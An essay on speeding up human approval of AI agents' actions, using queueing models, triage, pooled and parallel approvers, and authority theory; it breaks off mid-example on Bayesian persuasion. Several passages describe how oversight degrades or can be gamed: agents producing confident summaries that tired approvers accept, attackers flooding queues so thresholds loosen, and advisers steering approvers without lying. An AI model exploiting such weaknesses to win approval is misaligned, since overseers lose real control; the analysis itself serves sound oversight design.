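# Speeding up human approval of AI actions with AI triage, decision briefs and pooled approvers

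## What human approval involves and where the time goes

Human approval is a safeguard for AI systems that take actions. Before the system carries out certain kinds of action, a person with authority over it (the approver) must allow or refuse the action. Some coding assistants have a mode that prompts the user at every action, and some security products hold back a repair until an analyst clicks to approve it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares safeguards for AI agents, and approval at run time is the only one of them that pauses the agent until a person decides. The system can therefore act no faster than the person answers.

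For example, an AI system that defends a company's network might find signs at 02:14 that an intruder controls a file server. Disconnecting the server would keep the intruder from reaching other machines, but it would also cut off everyone who works on it. The system isn't authorized to do this alone, so it sends a request to the security analyst on call. The approval latency is the time from that request until the analyst's answer takes effect.

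### The parts of the delay

Notification is the time the request takes to reach a screen or phone that the analyst will look at. Waiting is the time it then sits unopened because the analyst is asleep or busy with another alert. During reading and checking, the analyst works out which machine is involved, what the evidence is, and whether a scheduled backup could explain it. The analyst then chooses an answer. Reading, checking and choosing make up the review time. Transmission comes last and is the time it takes for the answer to travel back and for the network equipment to carry it out.

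Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that notification takes 10 seconds, waiting 6 minutes, reading and checking 90 seconds, choosing 20 seconds and transmission 5 seconds. The total is 8 minutes 5 seconds, and waiting accounts for about three quarters of it. A tool that halves the time spent on review (reading, checking and choosing) saves 55 seconds, or about 11% of the total. If an analyst is already at a console and opens the request within 30 seconds, the total falls to 2 minutes 35 seconds. Review is then most of the delay, and halving it cuts the total to 100 seconds. The value of speeding up one step therefore depends on how long the others take, and better summaries are probably the wrong purchase for a company whose analysts are asleep when requests arrive.

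The contents of a request directly affect how long the review takes. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages from agents to people, has the agent contact a person when its confidence in the next step falls below a threshold, when the step has irreversible effects, or when the agent is stuck in a loop or has run out of permitted steps. Each message gives a reason, the context and what input the person has to supply. The form of the answer also matters. Some products let the person only allow or deny the action, while others offer graded options such as allowing it with a warning or requiring stronger proof of identity.

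An approver who has opened a request has not necessarily understood it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which sets out how to test claims about an agent's autonomy, measures both how long a person takes to acknowledge a handoff from an agent and how long they take to reach "competent control". It also counts the actions the agent takes in between. A dashboard that records only the time to acknowledgment would make the analyst at 02:20 look faster than he is.

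Four measures could shorten approval latency while leaving the decision with a person. A decision brief is a short AI-written account of the request, which may include options and a recommendation. In AI triage, an AI system ranks or filters requests, which determines which ones people see first or see at all. An approver pool is a group of people who take requests from a shared queue, often in shifts around the clock. Parallel approval sends one request to several approvers at once.

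| Measure | Parts it can shorten | Catch |
|---|---|---|
| Decision brief | Reading and checking; also choosing, if it carries a recommendation | The approver may check the brief instead of the evidence |
| AI triage | Waiting | Requests ranked low wait longer, unless the filter removes enough others |
| Approver pool | Notification and waiting | Someone has to be free, and has to know the network |
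| Parallel approval | Waiting, reading and choosing, if the first answer counts | If all must agree, the slowest approver sets the pace |

None of the four speeds up transmission much, because it depends on machinery. They don't speed up detection at all, because it happens before there is a request to approve. The intruder may have been inside for ten minutes or ten weeks before the AI system noticed anything.

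How much a delay hurts also depends on what the AI system can do while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who is only intermittently available and shared by many agents, each with its own task. In this model, an agent waiting for an answer continues with work that does not depend on it, and withdraws the question if it finds the answer in existing records first. Our network defender could likewise keep collecting logs and drop its request if the odd traffic turns out to be a backup. Not every product works this way. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automated investigation* lists a state in which an investigation has paused because a repair awaits approval.

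### The decision window, and what happens when nobody answers

The decision window is the time left to answer before the harm is done or can no longer be undone. Suppose the intruder broke in at 02:04 and will reach the backup server at 02:20. Detection took 10 of those 16 minutes, which leaves a window of 6 minutes. In general, if harm arrives a time *H* after the break-in and detection takes *D*, an approval latency *L* is short enough only when *L* < *H* − *D*. The 8-minute answer therefore comes too late, but the answer that takes 2 minutes 35 seconds arrives in time. If detection had taken 15 minutes, the window would have been one minute, and even the 100-second answer would have come too late.

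In practice, damage often builds up minute by minute, so a late answer may still be worth something, and defenders don't know *H* in advance. Windows also differ enormously between tasks. At the short end, *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try* (Witts, 2026) reports a Google Cloud executive's claim that intruders now move on from the first machine in under 30 seconds. Against such an intruder, the illustrative analyst would have 15 seconds left to read and choose, even with instant detection and no waiting.

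If no one answers in time, the system must either refuse or proceed by default. Microsoft's email protection in effect refuses. According to Microsoft, its repairs, such as deleting suspicious messages or turning off mail forwarding to outside addresses, do not run automatically. Microsoft's *Review and manage remediation actions in Office 365* explains that a request lapses after a week without an answer. A week is reasonable for a mailbox but far too long for the file server.

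The security company Sophos, whose staff respond to intrusions for customers, offers the other default, which is to proceed when nobody answers. In its "Collaborate" mode, staff need written authorization before they respond, but a customer can tick a box that lets them go ahead if they have tried calling every listed contact and nobody has acknowledged. These requests come from Sophos's staff rather than an AI system, but the same rule can apply to AI requests.

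The better default depends mostly on which mistake does less harm. Let *p* be the probability that an intruder controls the server, *h* the loss if it then stays connected, and *d* the loss from disconnecting it. If disconnection prevents all of *h*, proceeding has the lower expected loss when *p* × *h* > *d*, that is, when *p* exceeds *d*/*h*. If an outage does a tenth as much harm as a breach, the threshold is 10 percent. Being able to undo the disconnection keeps *d* small, and Microsoft's *View and manage actions in the Action center* lists isolating a device among the actions an administrator can undo. The calculation would be very different for wiping the server. Attackers can also exploit either default, by jamming the analyst's phone if the rule is to refuse or by faking an alarm if the rule is to proceed.

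### In the loop, on the loop and outside it

The best-known scale for dividing work between an operator and a computer comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles. The scale has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options (2), a short list (3) or a single suggestion (4). At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, then informs the person always (7), on request (8) or when it sees fit (9). At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

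The analyst who must approve the disconnection works at level 5. A message reading "disconnecting in 60 seconds unless you object" would move him to level 6. Sophos's "Authorize" mode, in which staff contain the threat and then tell the customer what they did, is level 7. Vendors let customers choose the level. Microsoft's device protection, for example, offers full automation or "semi" automation, under which some repairs wait for approval.

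A single number doesn't show which parts of the work are automated, though. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A request can sit at level 5 for the action even when software has done nearly all the acquiring and analysing. Decision briefs and AI triage shift more of those two functions to software. The analyst still decides whether to approve the action, but most of what he knows about the server reached him through the AI system.

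Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the step from level 5 to level 6 is a change in kind, not just degree. They define a person as in the loop when the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, as with an approval requirement. A person is on the loop when the process produces its decision by default but the person can prevent, change or override it, as with a veto. A person whose sign-off is mandatory is still in the loop, even if they give it routinely.

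The timeout rule therefore determines whether the analyst is in the loop or on it. If silence means refusal, he is in the loop, since nothing happens without him. If silence means "proceed", the server goes offline whether or not he wakes up, and approving only makes that happen sooner. He is then on the loop by Baum and Laux's definitions, even if the company's policy document says otherwise.

Baum and Laux describe three forms of supervision on the loop. A person can watch in real time and step in before an action takes effect. A person can review logs daily or weekly, which changes future behaviour but not the action already taken. Or a person can set the limits of permitted action in advance and revise them from experience. Someone who only reviews logs or writes rules is outside the loop for tonight's server. Their example is a self-driving car that brakes in an emergency. No one can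 intervene in time, but a person may have adjusted how sensitive the brakes are.

### Whether approval can keep up

Some argue that approval can be made fast enough. Most of the analyst's eight minutes was waiting, which staffing can remove. Better tools shorten the review, and combining requests spreads review time over more actions. Some agents bundle related actions into one decision, or request approval of a whole plan instead of each step. Many tasks also aren't urgent. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which drew on interviews and case studies of deployed agents, found that the longest delay users would accept was most often a matter of minutes, and that only 5 of 20 systems studied in detail needed to respond in real time. Those figures concern the agent's response time, not a person's approval, so they support the argument only indirectly. Still, if users will happily wait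 five minutes for a result, there is probably time for a one-minute check.

Others think that approving each action cannot scale, and that people should move to standing rules, automated review or supervision. Witts reports that at the RSA conference in March 2026, Vodafone's head of security said that human review of everything is "just not going to scale". Her counterpart at PayPal described cases in which the company is certain of a threat and lets software respond alone. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that sorts actions by reversibility and potential damage. A deny list blocks dangerous actions, an allow list lets low-risk actions through, and a person reviews only the rest. For example, the allow list might include disconnecting an ordinary file server at night but would not include disconnecting a hospital's patient records.

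The executives' remarks are assertions made at a trade event, and some of the speakers work for companies that sell automated defence. PayPal's example is also easier than the cases that approval requests exist for, in which nobody is certain. Supervision is also demanding. Baum and Laux point out that a supervisor has to stay vigilant without the engagement that comes from taking part. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations over three months. The tutors found the task repetitive and could not see whether their corrections changed anything. Their complaint would probably be familiar to people who review logs for a living, although the sample was small and a statistics course differs from a network under attack.

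A harsher view is that fast approval becomes a formality. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using AI agents wears down the abilities people need to oversee them. Approvers face more material than they can read. They tend to follow a machine's advice, or miss what it fails to flag, without adequate checking (automation bias), and they check less carefully as similar requests pile up (approval fatigue). With less practice, they also lose the skill to notice that something is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which developers treat approvals as evidence of success and train agents on them. If that happens, agents may come to produce confident, skimmable summaries that tired people accept. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* concludes that an agent whose approvals are a formality has more autonomy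 than its configuration states.

Mitchell and colleagues agree with advocates of better tools that tools help, and their own proposals include batch review and shifts, which also save time or spread the load. But they argue that tools are not enough, because explanations can be wrong, can anchor the reader and do nothing about long hours. Several of their other remedies deliberately slow approvers down, such as having them record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Their paper is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from related activities such as writing essays with a chatbot, so we don't yet know how quickly people who approve agents' actions get worse at it.

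The camps disagree less about values than about whether people who answer quickly still stop the bad requests, which can be measured. One way to measure it is a seeded test, which places a known-bad request among the real ones and blocks it from taking effect. Two underlying questions are how low approval latency can go before the approver has no time to take in the evidence, and whether a person who picks from options that an AI system framed still decides independently. Here, a decision is independent if different evidence would have changed it, even with the same recommendation from the AI system. For example, the analyst decided independently if they would have refused to disconnect the server had its logs pointed to a routine backup and the brief still recommended disconnecting it.

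## Theory of waiting: ranked queues, shared pools and parallel approvers

Queueing theory is the branch of probability that studies waiting lines. It was used early on for telephone exchanges, and it applies to approval almost unchanged, with requests in place of calls and approvers in place of operators. Before hiring or buying anything, a company can use it to estimate how much waiting a shared pool, a ranking or a decision brief would remove. The theory is much less useful for judging whether approvers read carefully, and most of the models below either assume an error rate or leave errors out.

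### Arrival rate, service rate and the Erlang C formula

The arrival rate, *λ*, is the average number of requests per minute. The service rate, *μ*, is how many requests one approver can finish per minute while busy, so the average review time is 1/*μ*. With *c* approvers, utilization is *ρ* = *λ*/(*cμ*), the fraction of their time they spend reviewing. If *ρ* reaches 1, requests arrive at least as fast as approvers can finish them, and the queue grows without limit.

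Suppose a company has four approvers, each with a private queue. A review takes 2 minutes on average (*μ* = 0.5 per minute), and each approver receives 0.4 requests a minute (*λ* = 0.4), so utilization is 80% (*ρ* = 0.8). The standard model assumes that requests arrive independently at a constant average rate (a Poisson process) and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Under those assumptions, the mean wait in a private queue is *ρ*/(*μ* − *λ*) = 0.8/0.1 = 8 minutes, even though each approver is idle for a fifth of the shift. The wait is long because requests bunch together and some reviews overrun, and approvers can't use earlier idle time to clear a later backlog.

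Now let all four draw from one queue, which receives 1.6 requests a minute. A request waits only if all four approvers are busy, and the Erlang C formula gives the probability of that. Let *a* = *λ*/*μ* be the offered load, which is the average number of approvers at work, here 3.2. Then

*C* = *A* / (*A* + (1 − *ρ*)*S*), where *A* = *a*ᶜ/*c*! and *S* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᶜ⁻¹/(*c* − 1)!

For the four approvers, *A* = 4.37 and *S* = 14.78, so *C* = 0.60. The mean wait is *C*/(*cμ* − *λ*) = 0.60/(2 − 1.6), or about 1.5 minutes, down from 8 minutes with the same people doing the same work. Van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017) explain in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* that separate queues allow one server to sit idle while jobs pile up at another, which a central queue makes impossible.

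A decision brief that halves the review time shortens the wait by much more than half, because it also lowers utilization from 80% to 40%. The mean wait in the shared queue then falls to about 2 seconds.

| Arrangement, 1.6 requests a minute in total | Mean wait | Mean wait plus review |
|---|---|---|
| Four private queues, 2-minute reviews | 8 min | 10 min |
| Four private queues, 1-minute reviews | 40 s | 1 min 40 s |
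| Shared queue, four approvers, 2-minute reviews | 1 min 29 s | 3 min 29 s |
| Shared queue, five approvers, 2-minute reviews | 19 s | 2 min 19 s |
| Shared queue, four approvers, 1-minute reviews | 2 s | 1 min 2 s |

In the last row, the minute of review accounts for nearly all the delay. Adding approvers beyond the fourth could save at most the remaining 2 seconds. To cut the delay below a minute, the company has to reduce the time approvers spend reading.

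People in a pool may not know the systems they're deciding about, and the formula doesn't account for this. If unfamiliarity makes each review 20% longer, or 2 minutes 24 seconds, utilization rises to 96% and the mean wait in the shared queue rises to almost 14 minutes, which is longer than in the private queues it replaced. At lower utilization, the same slowdown would hardly matter. A company that wants a shared pool should therefore probably measure how long reviewers take on requests from unfamiliar systems before it merges the queues.

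### Ranking the queue

AI triage can put urgent requests first. Suppose that in the shared queue with 2-minute reviews a tenth of requests are urgent, and that an approver always takes a waiting urgent request next but finishes the current review before doing so. Let *w* = *C*/(*cμ*), about 18 seconds, and let *ρ*₁ be the utilization due to urgent requests alone, here 0.08. The mean waits are

urgent: *w*/(1 − *ρ*₁) ≈ 19 seconds

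routine: *w*/((1 − *ρ*₁)(1 − *ρ*)) ≈ 97 seconds

The average wait over all requests is still 89 seconds, because ranking only moves waiting from urgent requests to routine ones. That can be a very good trade. With ranking, about 1.5% of urgent requests wait more than 2 minutes for someone to open them, compared with about 27% without it.

If the triage system ranks an urgent request as routine, the request waits 97 seconds on average instead of 19, which is longer than the 89 seconds it would have waited with no triage. Dividing the two formulas shows that a misranked request waits 1/(1 − *ρ*) times as long as a correctly ranked one. The factor is 5 at 80% utilization and 20 at 95%, where the urgent wait is about 30 seconds and the routine wait almost 10 minutes. The same ranking error therefore adds the most delay when the team is busiest. A company that tests its triage during a quiet period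 will see how often the ranking is wrong, but not how long those errors delay urgent requests when the team is busy.

Filtering, in which the triage system settles or discards some requests itself, does reduce the load. If it removes a quarter of the requests, the mean wait for the rest falls from 89 seconds to about 22. But no person reviews the requests that the filter removes, including any harmful ones it lets through.

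*Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) models a service of this kind, in which a chatbot tries each task first and a person takes what it can't resolve. In this model, the automated stage sets the arrival rate at the human stage, so a manager can't plan the two separately. For a single human agent, the system is feasible only if the leftover work fits within that person's time, meaning that the sum over task types of *λₖ*(1 − *pₖ*)/*μₖ* must not exceed 1, where *pₖ* is the chatbot's best success rate on type *k*. Similarly, four approvers who face 3 requests a minute at 2 minutes each have 6 minutes of work arriving every minute and only 4 minutes of time to do it in. The filter would have to settle at least a third of the requests on its own, and whether that is acceptable depends on which requests it settles.

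The arrival rate also depends on how many harmless actions a monitor flags. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that even a low false-positive rate can overwhelm a review queue when most actions are benign. If a company's agents take 80 harmless actions a minute and the monitor wrongly flags 2% of them, the approvers get 1.6 requests a minute, the load in our example. At 2.5% they get 2 a minute, which is all they can handle, and the queue never stabilizes. Changing the monitor's false-positive rate by half a percentage point can therefore affect approval latency more than adding a fifth approver.

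### Surges and square-root staffing

The formulas so far describe long-run averages, but requests often come in surges. Suppose the shared queue receives 3 requests a minute for 10 minutes, while four approvers who take 2 minutes per request can clear only 2 a minute. The backlog grows by 1 a minute, so at the end about 10 requests are waiting, and the next one to arrive will wait 10/2 = 5 minutes. When arrivals return to 1.6 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 0.4 a minute, so it takes another 25 minutes to clear, and the 10-minute surge delays answers for 35 minutes in total. The real figures would be a little worse, because about two requests would normally be waiting when the surge began. The people who answer robotaxis' requests for help faced this kind of backlog in 2025.

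A 5-minute wait plus a 2-minute review takes 7 minutes, which would miss the network defender's 6-minute decision window. Ranking helps if few requests are urgent. At the peak of the surge, an urgent request waits about 30 seconds for the next free approver, while an urgent request that the triage system misranked waits 5 minutes or more. Shorter reviews help regardless of the ranking. With 1-minute reviews, the team can clear 4 requests a minute, so requests arriving at 3 a minute don't build up a backlog, and the mean wait stays at about half a minute.

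The square-root staffing rule sets the number of approvers, *s*, that a company should employ at *s* = *R* + *β*√*R*, where *R* is the offered load and the manager chooses *β*. The margin above the load, *β*√*R*, can grow with the square root of the load because independent random fluctuations partly cancel out, so a large pool needs proportionally less slack. *Heavy-tailed queues in the Halfin-Whitt regime* (2017) attributes the early work on this setting to Erlang and Jagerman, and its formal statement to Halfin and Whitt.

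Our four approvers carry a load of 3.2, which corresponds to *β* ≈ 0.45. With ten times the traffic, the load is 32, and keeping the same *β* requires 35 approvers instead of 40. They would be busy 91% of the time, but the mean wait would be about 20 seconds, compared with 89 seconds for the team of four. This is the main argument for buying approval from a large shared service that covers many companies, though the penalty for unfamiliar systems applies there too.

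The rule assumes that requests arrive independently, which isn't true during an attack. An intruder who touches 25 machines can trigger 25 requests within seconds. Those requests share a cause, so they arrive together instead of averaging out. If all 25 reach four free approvers at once, the last request waits about 10.5 minutes, even though the day's average traffic has barely changed. The same intruder may also be attacking other customers of a shared service, in which case the larger pool gets a larger surge.

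Even without an attacker, demand tends to vary more than the rule allows for. In the Poisson model, the variance of demand equals its mean, but van Leeuwaarden and colleagues cite a growing number of studies of service systems in which the variance is well above the mean. They propose replacing √*R* with the measured standard deviation of demand. *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) also adapts the rule for demand that is more volatile than planned. If requests always came in bursts of 25, the standard deviation would be five times as large, and the team of 35 would need a margin of 15 approvers, rather than 3, above its load of 32.

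A reserve of that size would sit idle on most nights. Bundling the 25 requests into one question ("isolate these 25 machines?") removes the dependence and is usually cheaper, but a single mistake then affects all 25 machines. Bundling also relies on the AI system to judge correctly which requests belong together.

### Sending one request to several approvers

In parallel approval, the expected time depends on how many answers the rule requires. Suppose three approvers receive the same request and each takes an exponentially distributed time to respond, averaging 60 seconds. An exponential time has no memory, meaning that someone who hasn't answered after 30 seconds is no closer to answering than at the start. Three people working at once produce answers at three times the rate of one, so the first answer takes 60/3 = 20 seconds on average. Two people remain, and the next answer takes another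 60/2 = 30 seconds. The last person takes another 60. The first answer therefore comes at 20 seconds, the second at 50 and the third at 110. In general, the *k*th answer out of *n* takes

*m* × (1/*n* + 1/(*n* − 1) + … + 1/(*n* − *k* + 1))

where *m* is one person's average response time.

By this formula, ten approvers would produce a first answer in 6 seconds, which is impossible if the request takes 40 seconds to read. Adding approvers doesn't shorten the reading, because each of them has to read the whole request. Suppose every approver needs a fixed 40 seconds to read and then an exponential time averaging 20 seconds to decide. Each approver still averages 60 seconds, but the answers from three approvers arrive on average at about 47, 57 and 77 seconds. The first-answer rule then saves about 13 seconds rather than the 40 the formula predicts.

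It also takes more of the approvers' time. If the system cancels the other two copies once someone answers, the purely exponential case takes no extra time in total, since three people spend 20 seconds each. With fixed reading, three people spend 47 seconds each, or 140 seconds in total, on a request that one person could have answered in 60. A busy team that did this for every request would add more waiting time than it saved.

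Parallel approval helps much more with delays that take up nobody's attention. In the network defender's case, most of the delay was the 6 minutes before the analyst on call opened the request. If three analysts each take 6 minutes on average to look at their phones, and do so independently, the first will look after about 2 minutes, at no loss of time to the other two. It therefore makes sense to alert several people but let the first one who opens the request claim it.

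The rule also determines how many errors get through. Suppose each approver approves 20% of bad requests and refuses 5% of good ones. If their errors are independent, all three approve a bad request 0.8% of the time (0.2³), and at least two approve it 10.4% of the time.

Now suppose that half of each approver's 20% error rate comes from a misleading brief they all read. The brief misleads every approver on 10% of bad requests. On the other 90%, each approver errs independently with probability 1/9, which keeps the individual error rate at 20%. Requiring unanimous approval then lets through 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 10%, of bad requests.

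| Rule with three approvers | Mean time to an approval | Bad requests approved, independent errors | Bad requests approved, shared brief | Good requests refused, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer counts | 20 s | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Two matching answers | 50 s, or 110 s if the first two differ | 10.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| All must approve | 110 s | 0.8% | 10.1% | 14.3% |

The shared brief makes unanimity less effective by a factor of more than twelve, and adding approvers barely helps. Even with ten approvers, the rate would fall only from 10.1% to 10.0%. A company would gain more by giving one of the three approvers the raw logs and no brief, though that person's review would take longer. How much error approvers share has to be measured, and researchers have run experiments on whether a second person reduces automation bias.

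The first row is also optimistic because it assumes that fast approvers are as accurate as slow ones. If one of the three clicks "approve" within 5 seconds without reading, the first-answer rule lets that person approve nearly everything. Unanimity instead refuses one good request in seven, and it takes three people's time. With 1.6 requests a minute and 1-minute reviews, asking three people about every request would create 4.8 minutes of work per minute, more than a team of four can handle. Asking three people about only the urgent tenth, and one person about the rest, would keep utilization at 48%.

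### When the wait outlasts the window

In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) turns the queueing formula into a design rule for AI agents. SARC is a proposed architecture that converts legal and company obligations into checks that run while an agent works. One type of check suspends an action and sends it to a person. Besanson models these approvals as an Erlang C queue and compares the expected wait with the reversibility window, the time within which someone can still undo the action without the cost growing. If the expected wait is longer, he calls the escalation "structurally too slow", and the company must add approvers, change the conditions that trigger a request, or block that kind of action. If nobody can answer within the window, the system refuses the action.

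Besanson's worked example is a purchasing agent. An order of €50,000 or more waits for a manager, who has 600 seconds to approve, deny or change it. If the manager doesn't respond, the order is denied. Besanson argues that allowing actions by default would disable the safeguard under load, when many escalations would go unanswered. This is convincing for purchases, since the agent can resubmit the order in the morning, but less so for the network defender, because denying the request to disconnect the server leaves the intruder in place.

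The rule is useful because it lets a company check the claim that "a person is in the loop" with a simple calculation. But the mean wait is too lenient a test. Our four private queues have a mean wait of 8 minutes, so they pass with a 10-minute window, even though the manager also needs time to review and some requests wait far longer than average. In a private queue, the share of answers that arrive later than *t* minutes is *e* raised to the power −(*μ* − *λ*)*t*, which is 37% for *t* = 10. In the shared queue, about 4% of answers arrive later than 10 minutes. Both figures fall somewhat if the system withdraws requests at 10 minutes, because the queue shortens. A better rule would probably limit the share of requests whose wait and review together take longer than the window.

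One of Besanson's remedies, tightening the trigger so that the agent asks earlier, can also lengthen waits. He observes that a tighter trigger sends more requests, and that waits rise steeply as utilization approaches 1. Teaching the agent to plan around the rules avoids this, because the agent then proposes fewer actions that need approval. He estimates that an overloaded team gains more from halving requests than from hiring. In our example, halving requests cuts the mean wait from 89 seconds to about 5, while adding a fifth approver cuts it to 19.

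### Counting all the human attention

So far a brief that halves review time has looked like pure gain. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, argue that the saving is real only after counting the work that AI errors create later. They model a team that handles tasks either by hand or by reviewing an AI draft. Some bad drafts pass review and come back to the same team as repairs. AI help reduces the load only if

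review time + (probability that an error escapes × average repair time) < time to do the task by hand

If the brief that cuts review from 2 minutes to 1 also causes approvers to let through an extra 2% of requests that each take the team 30 minutes to clean up, the average work per request is 1 + 0.02 × 30 = 1.6 minutes, which is still less than 2. If the extra errors are 5%, the average is 2.5 minutes, which is worse than having no brief. At 1.6 requests a minute, the team would then have 4 minutes of work arriving every minute, which is all the time that four people have, and the queue would grow without limit. A dashboard that tracks only review time would still show a 50% improvement.

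The same accounting gives Bartolucci and Vivo's formula for the minimum share of tasks that must use the AI route to stop an overloaded team's queue from growing. In the surge of 3 requests a minute, at least two thirds of requests need briefs, assuming no extra repairs.

Waits can rise even when the average task gets shorter. A queue's mean wait depends on both the mean and the variability of service times, because one very long task holds up everything behind it. In Bartolucci and Vivo's illustration, manual tasks take about an hour with little variation. AI-assisted tasks take half an hour of review, but 15% of them come back for long repairs, so their average is 51 minutes. If a task arrives every two hours, their formula gives a mean wait of about 33 minutes for manual work and 42 minutes for AI-assisted work. The AI-assisted route has the shorter wait only when more than roughly three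 tasks arrive every four hours, when the manual team is close to its limit.

Bartolucci and Vivo also let the reviewer choose how carefully to check. A minute spent on one draft delays every task behind it, so checking causes more total delay when the queue is longer. A reviewer who weighs that delay against the risk of error will stop checking drafts whose risk is below a cutoff, and the cutoff rises as the queue grows. In one of their calculations, making risky drafts more common raised the cutoff from an 11% chance of error to 33%. Reviewers in the model skim because it is the sensible response to the queue, not because they are tired or biased, so a company that tells approvers to be more careful but leaves the backlog in place should expect little change.

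Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, give a similar choice to the software that decides which tasks reach a person at all. The AI gives each task a risk score, handles low-scoring tasks alone and escalates the rest. They prove that the cheapest policy raises the score needed for escalation as the backlog grows. It lowers that threshold when the AI becomes less reliable, provided that the added risk outweighs the added congestion. They also prove that if tasks too risky to automate arrive faster, on average, than people can review them, no policy can keep the queue finite and meet the safety standard. The company then has to add people or accept fewer tasks.

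Their simulation has 10 content-moderation tasks arriving each minute and five reviewers who each clear 1.2 a minute. (They give the team's capacity as 7.5 a minute, though five times 1.2 is 6. Both figures are below the arrival rate.) A fixed review threshold led to a severe error rate of 41%. Adjusting the threshold to the backlog cut this to 4.7%, and adjusting it to the AI's reliability as well cut it to 2.5%. But the average queue under the fixed policy was only 0.2 tasks, so the reviewers were hardly used. A better-chosen fixed threshold might well have closed much of the gap.

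If approvals follow the backlog rule, some actions that needed a person's consent an hour earlier go ahead without it every time the bar rises. An attacker who can create a backlog could use this to get a harmful action past the approvers. A safer version would keep the bar fixed for irreversible actions and let it move only for others.

Wang and Rachev assume that reviewers never make mistakes or get tired, and leave fatigue to future work. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) drops that assumption for coding agents. In its model, each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention and makes a careless approval more likely, so the rule for when to ask also affects how reliable the answers are. Safety is highest when the agent escalates only some of its actions. Because this result comes from a model and not a study of human reviewers, it is better evidence that escalating too much can reduce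 safety than of how much escalation is best.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report prepared for the Australian government, includes "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among its failure modes. A company can guard against this without loosening its approval standards by slowing its agents down. In the surge example, limiting the agents to 2 requests a minute would keep the approvers' backlog from growing, though work would wait on the agents' side instead. That delay is acceptable for an agent that writes code or buys supplies. But an agent that defends a network can't slow the intruder down, so its approvers need spare capacity before the attack begins.

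## Theory of who decides when an adviser prepares the choice

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A person can have formal authority but little real authority. Top executives, for example, often rubber-stamp the projects their divisions propose. An approval requirement gives the approver formal authority, but how much real authority they have depends mostly on what they know.

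### Thirty seconds against an AI system that has read everything

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss has to choose among projects that look identical until someone investigates them. A subordinate investigates and suggests one. The boss can investigate too, and she has formal authority, meaning she can always overrule him. If she learns what the projects are worth, she picks the best one for her and has both formal and real authority. If she learns nothing, she sensibly accepts his suggestion, because a choice of her own could easily be worse, and real authority then lies with the subordinate.

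Let *E* be the probability that the boss becomes informed, *e* the probability that the subordinate does, and *B* the value to her of her best project. Let *α* be the fraction of *B* that she can expect if the subordinate's favourite project goes ahead. Before the cost of her own effort, her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

The network analyst is in her position when he has 30 seconds to answer an AI system that has read every log. Suppose 30 seconds give him a 10% chance of understanding the case himself, while the AI system understands it 95% of the time. Its proposal then determines the outcome in 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%, of cases, although nothing happens without his click. He still gets 87% of the best achievable value if *α* is 0.9, but only 53% if *α* is 0.5. A longer review that raised his chance of understanding to 30% would add only about 3 percentage points if *α* is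 0.9, but more than 10 if it is 0.5.

In the model, extra checking is worth less when the subordinate is better informed or wants the same things as the boss. A sensible approver will therefore check less as the AI system improves, which leaves him less prepared when it is wrong.

Urgency has a similar effect. Suppose the benefit of acting falls steadily to zero over a 6-minute decision window, and checking takes a minute on average to reveal the truth, with the same chance of success at every moment. Ignoring discounting, Aghion and Tirole's formula makes checking worthwhile only while the number of minutes left exceeds *α*/(1 − *α*). If *α* is 0.9, the threshold is 9 minutes, which is longer than the window, so the analyst should approve at once without checking. If *α* is 0.5, the threshold is 1 minute, so he should check for up to 5 minutes.

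These results assume that an uninformed boss never expects to lose by accepting the suggestion. That assumption often fails for AI actions. Disconnecting a hospital's patient records, for example, could be far worse than doing nothing. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case with one harmful project. If the subordinate can supply evidence that the boss can verify, the boss can refuse until the evidence rules out the harmful project. The analyst could do this in 30 seconds, for example by refusing any disconnection unless the request links to the live list of systems that depend on the server. A sentence in the brief saying that no critical system depends on it wouldn't be enough, because he can't verify it.

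More approvers don't necessarily mean more checking. If several approvers share responsibility equally, each bears only part of the consequences and can hope that a colleague will look. Suppose a lone approver would have a 50% chance of fully understanding a request. In Aghion and Tirole's equations, if the burden of effort is quadratic and the AI system's own diligence stays the same, the chance that at least one of two approvers fully understands it is 36%. With three approvers, it is 33%. Extra approvers help more when each can easily do a little checking but would find it hard to do much more. Parallel approval therefore works better if each approver has a separate, small thing to verify.

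Aghion and Tirole also find that firms do best with somewhat overloaded bosses, because subordinates try harder when they expect fewer interventions. This benefit probably doesn't carry over to AI systems, because they don't need the prospect of getting their way to do work such as reading logs.

### Winning approval without a false statement

An adviser can also steer an approver who has plenty of time and reasons perfectly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor and a judge, and the same numbers work for approvals. Suppose 30 of every 100 proposed actions are warranted, and the approver approves an action when the chance that it is warranted is at least one half. He refuses all 100 if he has no further information, and approves the 30 warranted ones if he has full information.

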